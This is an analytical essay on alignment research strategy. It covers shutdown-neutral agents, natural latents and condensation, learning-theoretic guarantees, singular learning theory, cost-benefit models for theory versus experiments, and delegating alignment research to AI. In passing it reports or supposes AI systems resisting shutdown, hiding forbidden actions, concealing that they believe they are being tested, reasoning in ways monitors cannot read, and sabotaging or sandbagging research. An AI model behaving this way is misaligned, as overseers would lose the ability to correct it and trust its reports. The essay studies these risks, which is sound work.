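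Thorstad objects that neutrality reduces performance too much. Suppose an agent could collect one coin in a short life or 1,000 in a long one. An ordinary agent would always choose the long life, but a neutral one would choose it only half the time and average about 500 coins. The loss has no upper limit, since the long life could offer any number of coins. A defender can reply that people could decide how long the agent runs, and that an agent willing to work for a longer life also has a reason to resist being shut down.

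Thorstad also questions whether shutdown is as hard a problem as Thornley thinks. A dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but may still drop it when asked. An AI could likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request would be evidence that continuing is dangerous, and an AI that cared about people's wishes would dislike defying them. This is plausible for an AI that cares, but premise 3 gives reason to doubt that its concern would last through a capability jump. Thornley's proposal doesn't rely on that concern, which makes it more useful as a backup. It still doesn't give the AI a good goal, so people have to notice the harm and shut the AI down in time.

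### Concepts that different minds share

An AI system's goal can survive a change in the system's concepts only if the system can still express that goal afterward. Wentworth's program is based on the hypothesis that facts about the world largely determine which concepts are useful, so very different minds will form many of the same ones. If this is right, people might be able to find their own concepts inside an unfamiliar system.

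Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make part of this precise. Two observers, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ given Λ) = P(X₁ given Λ) × P(X₂ given Λ)
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂

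Temperature is an example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, measuring any sizable region gives the temperature, so the information is redundant. Given the temperature, the detailed motions of molecules in one region provide practically no more information about those in a distant one, so temperature mediates between them.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable meets both conditions, then any variable Bob could use to explain the relationship between X₁ and X₂ determines hers. This is because Bob's variable must capture everything the two parts have in common, which includes Alice's variable. The reverse also holds. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his explanation, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if each part reveals her variable by itself.

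The theorem also works when its conditions hold only approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree, so knowing one leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other on average. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias could work out the result with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty. Theories of ideal agents still lack a comparable guarantee.

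Some useful concepts are not natural latents. Suppose two witnesses agree 90 percent of the time about whether a light was on, and it was on half the time. Neither report determines the other, so no variable meets both conditions exactly. If Alice uses the first witness's report as her variable, the second witness's report leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, out of a possible 1. Human values may be more like these reports than like temperature, because no single example shows everything a person means by "fair".

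The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and to agree on how to divide the world into those parts. Demski points out in *Condensation and Relevance* that a rival theory requires agents to agree on a few variables at the start. Such agreement is a reasonable assumption for the readings of scientific instruments. It is harder to justify between people and a system that has become much better at predicting than they are, although the two might still agree about ordinary events that both predict well.

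That rival theory is Sam Eisenstat's condensation, which Demski explains in *Condensation* (2025) by imagining an information desk. Clerks answer visitors' questions by fetching notebooks, and the aim is to fetch as few pages as possible. Suppose answers about fluids need 60 pages of their own, answers about populations need 50, and both also need the same 40 pages on differential equations.

| Arrangement | Pages for a fluid question | Pages for a population question | Pages for both |
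|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook containing everything | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Two notebooks, each with its own copy of the shared pages | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| Three notebooks, one containing only the shared pages | 100 | 90 | 150 |

Only the last arrangement is best for every kind of visitor, and it makes differential equations a separate concept. Eisenstat proves that people who organize the same information nearly as well as possible can translate their concepts into one another's. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* shows that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of this result. Condensation also covers whole hierarchies of concepts, but its guarantee is less exact when the organization is imperfect, because information can leak from one concept into its neighbors.

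Work on concepts addresses the part of the change test that tiling leaves out. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that this work has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. Soares wrote in 2022 that Wentworth was working on the actual problem, and that success would solve a big part of it if the key hypothesis held. Soares doubted the hypothesis, particularly the idea that understanding objective concepts would let people understand an alien mind's concepts. He thought Wentworth's approach was slightly less likely to work than interpretability good enough to aim one of the first AGIs, and that both were very unlikely.

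He said that even complete success would be only step one toward directing a system's motivation at a chosen concept. A commenter added that researchers would also need to know what form a mind stores its concepts in, and expected many forms to be equally natural.

Wentworth and Lorell can answer doubts about the hypothesis with evidence from existing minds. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have divided the world into likely meanings. Researchers can also often merge separately trained networks or graft parts of one onto another, which would be surprising if each network had its own private concepts. But this evidence comes from humans and from networks trained largely on what humans produce, so it is weaker evidence about a system far more capable than either.

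### Guarantees for agents that learn

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda studies agents that start out ignorant and have to learn how their world works. Learning theorists measure success by regret:

regret = value the best policy would have achieved − value the agent achieved

A guarantee that average regret shrinks toward zero applies whether an agent learns by changing its weights, writing notes or running experiments. The approach is therefore well suited to Soares's worry about capability gains that come from outside training.

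Many such guarantees assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers, an assumption called realizability. AIXI violates it when it meets a copy of itself. Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism relaxes it by replacing a single probability distribution with a set of them. The agent evaluates each policy by its worst expected result in the set:

value(policy) = minimum over P in the set of the expected utility under P

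Suppose crossing a bridge is worth 10 if it holds and −20 if it collapses, while a detour is worth 2. If the agent knows only that the bridge holds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.99, the worst-case expected value of crossing is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and it takes the detour. If it can raise the lower limit to 0.9, the worst-case expected value is 7, and it crosses. The agent doesn't need to know the true probability for this guarantee to hold. The probability only has to lie in the range, which is a much weaker requirement than having the exact hypothesis.

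In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski suggests that infra-Bayesianism could help ensure that agents keep cautious strategies when they modify themselves. One such strategy is quantilization, in which an agent picks at random from, say, the best 5 percent of ordinary actions instead of searching for the best one. This limits the damage from a flawed proxy, but an agent that trusts its proxy would want to remove the limit. A proof that a quantilizing agent would keep the limit would connect Kosoy's work directly to the change test.

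A commenter on Soares's review had designed an agent that provably would not try to kill everyone if people set one parameter high enough, and that would eventually at least match human intelligence. The proof assumed realizability, and nobody could run the agent in practice. The commenter saw these as problems for computer science rather than philosophy. That may be right, but someone would still have to show that the proof applies to a trained network, or build a competitive system to which it applies. Kosoy's approach faces the same difficulty, and a regret bound is only as good as the utility function it uses.

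### How training selects a rule

To aim a system at a goal, developers need to know which of the rules that fit the training data it will learn. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar showed in 2023 how bad things would be if nothing favored one rule over another. As Thorstad explains, they assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that makes it behave optimally in training. They then put the agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or go on to states it has never visited.

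If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, we can swap its reward for shutdown with its reward for another unvisited state that the agent could keep returning to. The new function fits the training just as well, but a sufficiently patient agent that learned it would avoid shutdown. If there are nine such states, each function that favors shutdown has nine equally likely counterparts that do not, so the agent would choose shutdown at most about one time in ten.

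Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will not steal an unattended albino snake, even though nobody taught them about that case. Networks similarly learn general features, such as what counts as theft, and apply them to new situations. This criticism seems right, but it shows only that some functions are more likely than others, so researchers still need a way to find out which ones.

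Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, is an attempt to supply one. For any rule that a network could learn, consider all the settings of the weights whose loss is within ε of the rule's own loss L. As ε shrinks, the volume of those settings shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. A rule with a small λ is simple for the network, in the sense that many settings produce nearly the same behavior. After n training examples, an ideal Bayesian learner prefers the rule with the lowest value of

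n × L + λ × ln n

If two rules fit the data equally well, the one with the smaller λ is favored. For example, if f has a λ of 2 and g has a λ of 4, then after 1,000 examples f is favored by about 1,000², or a million, to one. If the more complicated rule fits slightly better, it is favored once there is enough data. If its loss is 0.01 lower and its λ is 40 higher, it becomes favored at about 43,000 examples. This is one way theory can explain a sudden change during training.

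The rule that is easiest for a network to learn may not be the one its developers intended. In CoinRun, always running right was probably easier to learn than recognizing and pursuing a coin. Developers could use the theory to detect that their data favored the wrong rule, then add examples in which the two rules lead to different actions.

*You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues for applying this theory to alignment on the grounds that a system's behavior in new situations depends on its internal structure, which the training data shape. Developers now adjust the data by trial and error, which the paper compares to alchemy. The hope is that a theory of the whole chain, from data to structure to behavior, could turn this into engineering. This is more a research agenda than a result. UK AISI lists as still open the basic question of why different training runs with identical architectures can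 end in different kinds of solution, with some models memorizing while others generalize.

The formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner, and gradient descent may behave differently. The theory also covers only changes in the weights, not what a system learns from its own notes. Defenders can reply that the weights determine what a system does with its notes, so it is still essential to know what training put in the weights. This is a good reply for the first notes a system writes, but it weakens as the notes accumulate and lead the system into situations nobody considered during training.

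### Agents, concepts or learning

The programs do well on different tests, and their weaknesses mostly fall in different places.

| Program | Any design | New concepts and reflection | Setting a goal | Checks on current systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded agency and tiling | Any agent close enough to the ideal, but nobody can yet say how close | Reflection more than new concepts | No | Very hard |
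| Neutrality about shutdown | Any system that behaves as the conditions require | An answer to one kind of reflection; successors remain a gap | One property only | Yes |
| Natural latents and condensation | Any system that shares some predictions with people | New concepts only | Identifies a target | Possible in principle |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Any learner that meets the guarantee | Any kind of learning, for a given goal | No | Very hard |
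| Singular learning theory | Systems with trained weights | Changes made by training | Possibly | Yes |

The argument from sharp generalization most directly supports a theory of how learning shapes goals. The asymmetry argument starts from errors that training leaves in a system's goals, and only a theory of learning can explain how those errors arise or how to avoid them. A theorem about stable goals would only help preserve them.

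A theory of learning is not enough on its own, however. It might predict which region of weights training will reach, but developers also have to know which region corresponds to deferring to people. That requires a theory of concepts, or at least a reliable way to find a concept inside a network. Researchers who study concepts can fairly argue that their work comes first, because nobody can aim a system at something they can't identify. Developers therefore need both theories, one to identify the target and the other to explain how training could make a system pursue it.

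Theorists of ideal agents have a strong reply too. Even if developers identify the right goal and train it in, a system that can redesign itself may discard it, and experiments on systems that can't redesign themselves won't reveal the danger. Neither singular learning theory nor natural latents addresses whether such a system would keep its goal. But the reply supports work on self-modification and trust much more than it supports decision theory in general. Theorists would also still have to extend their results to systems with inconsistent preferences and changing concepts, which companies are likely to build.

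The argument most needs an account of how goals change when a trained network keeps learning without changes to its weights, and none of the five programs offers one yet. Kosoy's guarantees cover that kind of learning but take the goal as given. Singular learning theory may explain where goals come from, but it only covers learning that changes the weights. A theory that joined the two would also have to make predictions that could fail. For example, a good theory of learning should let researchers predict a result like Anthropic's with ethical advice before anyone trains the model, and then predict whether the improvement will last once the model has a memory and months of its own work to learn from.

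## What the argument implies for dividing research effort

Someone could accept all five premises and still want most alignment researchers to run experiments. According to premise 5, a principled theory would still apply after a capability jump, but it won't help if nobody has finished it by then. The right division of effort therefore depends on how likely techniques are to break, how much each kind of research would help, and how long the theory would take.

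### A calculation with invented numbers

Let p be the chance that alignment techniques break at a capability jump, which is roughly the chance that premises 1 to 4 are all true. If each of the four had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, p would be about 41 percent.

Suppose a funder can pay for one more unit of research, meaning some large fixed amount of effort, and measures its value by how much it lowers the chance of a catastrophe. A unit of theory is worth a if techniques break. A unit of empirical work is worth b if they hold and c if they break. If theory is worth nothing when techniques hold, it is the better choice when

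p × a > (1 − p) × b + p × c

which is the same as

p > b / (a + b − c)

The numbers in this example are invented. Let b be 0.05, so that a unit of empirical work lowers the risk by five percentage points if techniques hold, and let c be 0.005.

| Value of theory if techniques break (a) | Theory is the better choice when p is above |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 34% |
| 0.02 | about 77% |
| 0.005 | never |

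The three rows could describe the same theory with different deadlines. Suppose finishing the theory before the jump would lower the risk by 0.1. Then a is 0.1 if researchers are certain to finish in time, 0.02 if they have a one in five chance, and 0.005 if they have a one in 20 chance. In the last case, even someone who is sure that techniques will break has no reason to prefer theory. The premises can raise p to nearly 1, but they don't establish how likely researchers are to finish the theory in time.

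Real estimates of these values are rare. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano guessed that solving the alignment problem as he defines it might cut the risk from 10 percent to 5 percent, and that one more person could easily achieve a thousandth of that reduction, lowering the risk by one in 20,000. At that rate, a unit of empirical work in the example would be the work of about a thousand people. He did not give separate figures for theory and experiment.

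Some theory would be useful even if alignment techniques keep working. UK AISI wants to identify the main factors that influence learning and turn them into "levers of control", which would help developers whether or not a jump comes. If a unit of such theory is worth 0.02 in either case, the threshold falls from 77 percent to 67 percent. Theories of ideal agents probably have less of this added value, because they are harder to apply to present systems.

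The formula compares only the next unit of each kind, and that unit is usually worth less in a crowded field. Suppose that doubling the effort in a field halves the value of adding more. A funder should then divide the effort so that the next unit is worth the same in both fields, which gives

theory's share = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b + p × c)

| Chance that techniques break (p) | Theory's share if a = 0.02 | Theory's share if a = 0.1 |
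|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 18% |
| 30% | 14% | 45% |
| 50% | 27% | 65% |
| 90% | 65% | 90% |

When p is 30 percent and a is 0.02, the simple comparison favors empirical work by a factor of six, but theory should still get about a seventh of the effort. So even people who think the argument from sharp generalization is probably wrong can have good reason to support more theory than the field now has.

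### How fast could theory advance?

Soares guessed in 2022 that theory would take a century at the pace of the preceding decade, which implies a very low value of a. The deadline may be close. Lermen (2026) cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May 2026 estimated a 60 percent chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Such automation would not necessarily cause a capability jump, but it is the most widely accepted way one could happen. If Soares was right about the pace and the jump came at the end of 2028, theorists would have about two years to do 96 years of work and would need to work nearly 50 times as fast.

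Soares favors this research anyway, because he hopes that one of many attempts will succeed. He doubted Wentworth's program, but wrote that if he had the same doubts about a hundred mostly unrelated programs with two hundred people working on them, he would start to think the odds were favorable. Suppose each program had an independent 1 percent chance of solving the problem in time. The chance that at least one would succeed is

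1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 percent

With only five programs, it is about 5 percent. Soares mainly feared that too few people would try, which he called "death by problem not assailed".

This reasoning holds only if the programs would fail for different reasons. If they all relied on the false assumption that trained networks resemble ideal agents, they would fail together. New recruits might also avoid the hardest questions. A participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* concludes from two decades of alignment research that "it just doesn't seem to work to point people at the problem". Theory's share of the budget could then grow without much change in a.

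Theoretical progress can also speed up. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a period of about 15 months in which a new principle gave researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, many concrete problems to solve. Progress on those problems clarified the research goals, which led to more technical progress. This is an insider's account and does not show that the work will be finished in time, but it is a reason not to assume that theory will keep advancing at its 2010s pace.

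A more basic complaint is that theorists work on abstract questions unconnected to any actual model. If alignment advances mainly by trial and error, as deep learning has, *a* is close to zero whatever the deadline. The complaint applies much more to decision theory than to theories of how networks learn.

### How much can experiments teach beforehand?

Christiano made the case for learning from real systems in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. He agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before then. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures, set standards for interpretability that their tools don't yet meet, and study in advance how an AI might behave well in order to deceive its developers. In terms of the calculation, he thinks c is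 much larger than Yudkowsky does.

He also thinks p is lower. Developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases, so they don't have to train it at a low level and hope its behavior carries over to a much higher one. He sees nothing in the foreseeable ways of building AI that would require such a drastic transfer. This reply is strong if most gains come from training, but weaker if a system learns a great deal between training updates, as Soares expects.

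Christiano concedes some points that support doing theoretical research, though not putting it first. He thinks companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failures will not force them to solve it in time. He therefore expects people to depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions. If the problem is severe and appears quickly, he would also rather start with a plan that looks as if it could work on paper.

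Armstrong went further than Christiano, since his team had already turned from theory to experiments. In the email that Soares published, he wrote that the experiments had given the team a much better understanding of how an AI's concepts break down in new situations. If experiments are the quickest way to produce good theory, the calculation separates the two too sharply, and some of theory's value should count toward b and c.

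In *AI alignment metastrategy*, Kosoy criticizes the "incrementalist" approach, in which developers find a way to make AI more capable, look for a way to align the new system, test the result and repeat. Kosoy expects some advances to change the design so much that no small modification of the old alignment techniques will work. Developers would then be stuck for a dangerously long time, and much of their earlier alignment work might be wasted.

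The tests are another weak point. Developers could count a system as aligned if it behaves well enough to make a profitable product, but a system might cooperate only as long as people have power over it. Working interpretability tools could reveal its motives, but Kosoy asks how anyone would know the tools work without a theory or some other reliable measurement to check them against. This is a good argument for theory even if progress is smooth, because b depends partly on whether researchers can trust their tests.

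Kosoy also worries that each new capability will leak to less careful developers before anyone has aligned it. The essay compares this to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Empirical work that speeds up dangerous AI could do net harm, which would make c negative. If c is −0.01 and a is 0.02, the threshold falls from 77 percent to about 63 percent. But the comparison fits much less well for the many empirical researchers who study models that companies have already built.

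### Why interpretability teams changed course

Interpretability researchers face a similar choice between deep understanding and quick results. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could understand how AI systems work internally before those systems became overwhelmingly powerful. Anthropic's interpretability team was trying to fully explain how neural networks work by breaking them into understandable components and describing how they interact.

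*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year, toward work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce. Meanwhile, current models had created urgent work, because they had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models were "thinking" when they did so. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

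Another reason is that developers may become less able to monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This safety technique is weakening as models become more capable, much as premise 4 predicts. But the change is gradual, and researchers noticed it by measuring it, so they have had a chance to develop a replacement.

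One candidate is to translate a model's internal activity into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) does this with two language models. The first describes a list of internal values in ordinary text, and the second tries to reconstruct the values from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the text has to contain information about the model's internal activity, but training does not directly require it to be a faithful explanation. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on its products, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defense.

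Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether AGI goes well, with experiments to measure its progress. Soares complained in 2022 that interpretability researchers were already aiming too low to understand and reshape the first artificial minds in time. By his standard, both teams have moved further from the central problem.

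These decisions are evidence that well-informed researchers now expect more from quick results than from complete understanding, but they don't settle how the whole field should divide its effort. Company teams have access to the leading models and are responsible for their safety, so urgent work on those models falls to them. If these teams stop working on the long-term questions, an additional outside researcher on those questions may be more useful than before.

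Researchers also disagree about the prospects for fully understanding neural networks. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In an older image-processing network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Ordinary design improvements raised that share to 99 to 100 percent, with no change in the network's size or training data. Cammarata calls the claim a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is much less than knowing what a system is trying to achieve.

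### What changes when AI can prove theorems

A participant in *What kind of alignment research do you hope to speed up anyway?* thought AI could help with tiling theory if it were "less liable to confabulate fake proofs". Proof assistants have largely solved that problem, and the mathematical results of 2026 show how far AI can get with them. A theorist who can state a conjecture precisely may soon get a checked proof or a counterexample in hours.

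How much this raises a depends on how theorists spend their time. If a fraction s of their work consists of proving things, and AI makes that part k times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Suppose proofs become 100 times faster. Soares's century of work would then take about 11 years if proving makes up 90 percent of it, but about 60 years if proving makes up 40 percent. In the second case, even instant proofs would not bring the total below 60 years.

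The rest of the work includes choosing definitions, which a proof assistant can't evaluate. Suppose a theorist defines an honest AI as one that never states a falsehood. An AI could supply a valid proof that a certain design meets this definition. But a system that never speaks also meets it, as does one that misleads people by choosing which truths to tell. Byrnes lists safe AGI design among the subjects that have no automatic checker.

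Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, considers this the main bottleneck. AI can suggest ways to turn a vague worry into a precise question, but Africa thinks people still have to judge whether the question captures the worry, and expects they will for at least 18 months. He therefore thinks senior researchers who can choose good directions are becoming much more valuable, and that funders should stop paying for the capacity to carry out projects.

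Reports from theorists are consistent with this. In a 2026 discussion, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, one participant said that AI had dramatically sped up coding and was good at simple empirical tests, but was otherwise "mostly Google Search Plus Plus". In *Automated alignment research abductively*, an AI assistant took about 30 minutes to write four complete theoretical papers on how chatbots' incentives can conflict with their users' interests. When papers can be written this quickly, someone still has to decide which of them matter. The mathematician Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the real product of mathematics is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs were always a by-product.

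Fast proofs from AI can still improve definitions indirectly. If an AI proves within an hour that a proposed definition of honesty counts a silent system as honest, the theorist can move on to another definition instead of perhaps spending months on a bad one. ARC's experience of technical progress leading to conceptual clarity suggests that this effect could be large, so treating proofs and definitions as separate work probably underestimates the benefit of fast proofs.

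But AI also speeds up experiments. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had developed training methods to reduce ten common alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. The methods outperformed ideas from experienced researchers, and the best one still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. If AI multiplied a, b and c by the same factor, the threshold for p would not change. If it tripled the value of empirical work but raised the value of theory by only 70 percent, the threshold would rise from 77 to about 89 percent. Better theorem-proving therefore doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for moving effort to theory.

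### Slowing development instead

People who expect techniques to break and theory to take too long may conclude that the world should slow AI development. In the example, if a delay raised the chance of finishing the theory in time from one in five to three in five, the value of a would rise from 0.02 to 0.06 and the threshold would fall to about 48 percent. Slowing down and working on theory therefore support each other.

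Kosoy's preferred strategy puts theory first but still requires experiments. The world would stop as much other work on AI capabilities as it could while researchers developed a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, until they could propose an alignment method with high confidence. They would then test the theory in experiments designed to do little harm if it was wrong, and return to the mathematics if a test failed. Kosoy thinks a competent civilization would do this, but admits that the theory is far from complete and that the plan can fail if other developers don't stop.

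A more extreme option is to postpone transformative AI indefinitely. Kosoy objects that people would then have to manage without AI's help to prevent anyone from building a dangerous system, and would give up enormous benefits. Yudkowsky favors stopping AI work until technology can enhance human intelligence, then letting the enhanced people solve alignment. Kosoy doubts that this would be quick enough, and worries that large changes to a brain could change its values in ways that are hard to detect, leaving the enhanced people misaligned.

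Soares doubted in 2022 that AI companies or governments would coordinate, though he supported attempts to prove him wrong. He suggested practicing on something easier, such as pandemic preparedness, since the world had just received a severe warning. He also noted that an alliance of careful developers would still need a way to use the time it gained. Each year of delay makes it cheaper for someone outside the alliance to build a dangerous system. Leaders must also be able to tell a real solution from a bad one. A pause therefore increases the value of theory only if people do the research during it.

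### Giving the work to AI researchers

Another response is to let AI do the research that people are too slow to finish. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recommends aiming first for AI systems that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building such a system is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and that people might succeed at it even if they could not build the superintelligence by themselves.

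Carlsmith compares kinds of research by how easily people can judge the results. Some projects have a single number to improve. Others resemble ordinary science, where experiments and mathematics help people tell good work from bad. Conceptual work, such as a new theory of agency, may allow neither kind of check, so people have to judge it by thinking and arguing, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement this way. He therefore expects experimental alignment research to be easier to automate, and suggests using the resulting AI researchers to find better ways of checking conceptual work.

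This plan reverses the order that theory-first researchers recommend. It fails if the experiments depend on good concepts. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that they do, and suspects that some current experiments don't measure what the researchers think they do. If so, training an AI on feedback from experiments and proofs would produce a good researcher only by luck. For example, an AI that got better at lowering a deception score might never check whether the score measures deception.

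The AI systems doing the research may also already be past the jump in capabilities, which is the problem Soares saw with the ELK reporter. Developers would then have to align these systems before they could trust their research. A contributor to the discussion of *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* adds that it may be hard to stop at a system that can do research by itself but is not yet much more capable than people.

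Carlsmith expects at least a short window before a disaster in which somebody has an AI that can do expert-level alignment research, because he thinks an AI capable of escaping human control would probably also be capable of that research. It is less clear that the AI would do the research honestly. An AI with its own aims could sabotage the work or pretend to be less able than it is, and people would find this hardest to detect in conceptual research.

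Developers could reduce this risk by giving AI only the parts of the research they can check. An AI would search for proofs and counterexamples, and a proof assistant would verify them. Even a system with bad aims could not get a false theorem past a sound checker, though it could withhold a counterexample it had found. People would still have to choose the definitions, which is the slowest part of the work.

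A full handover to AI researchers would be faster but would still take time. To do a century of theory in one year, they would have to work a hundred times as fast as the theorists of the 2010s, and people would have to spend that year checking the results instead of building more capable systems. Carlsmith considers this kind of restraint extremely important to the plan.
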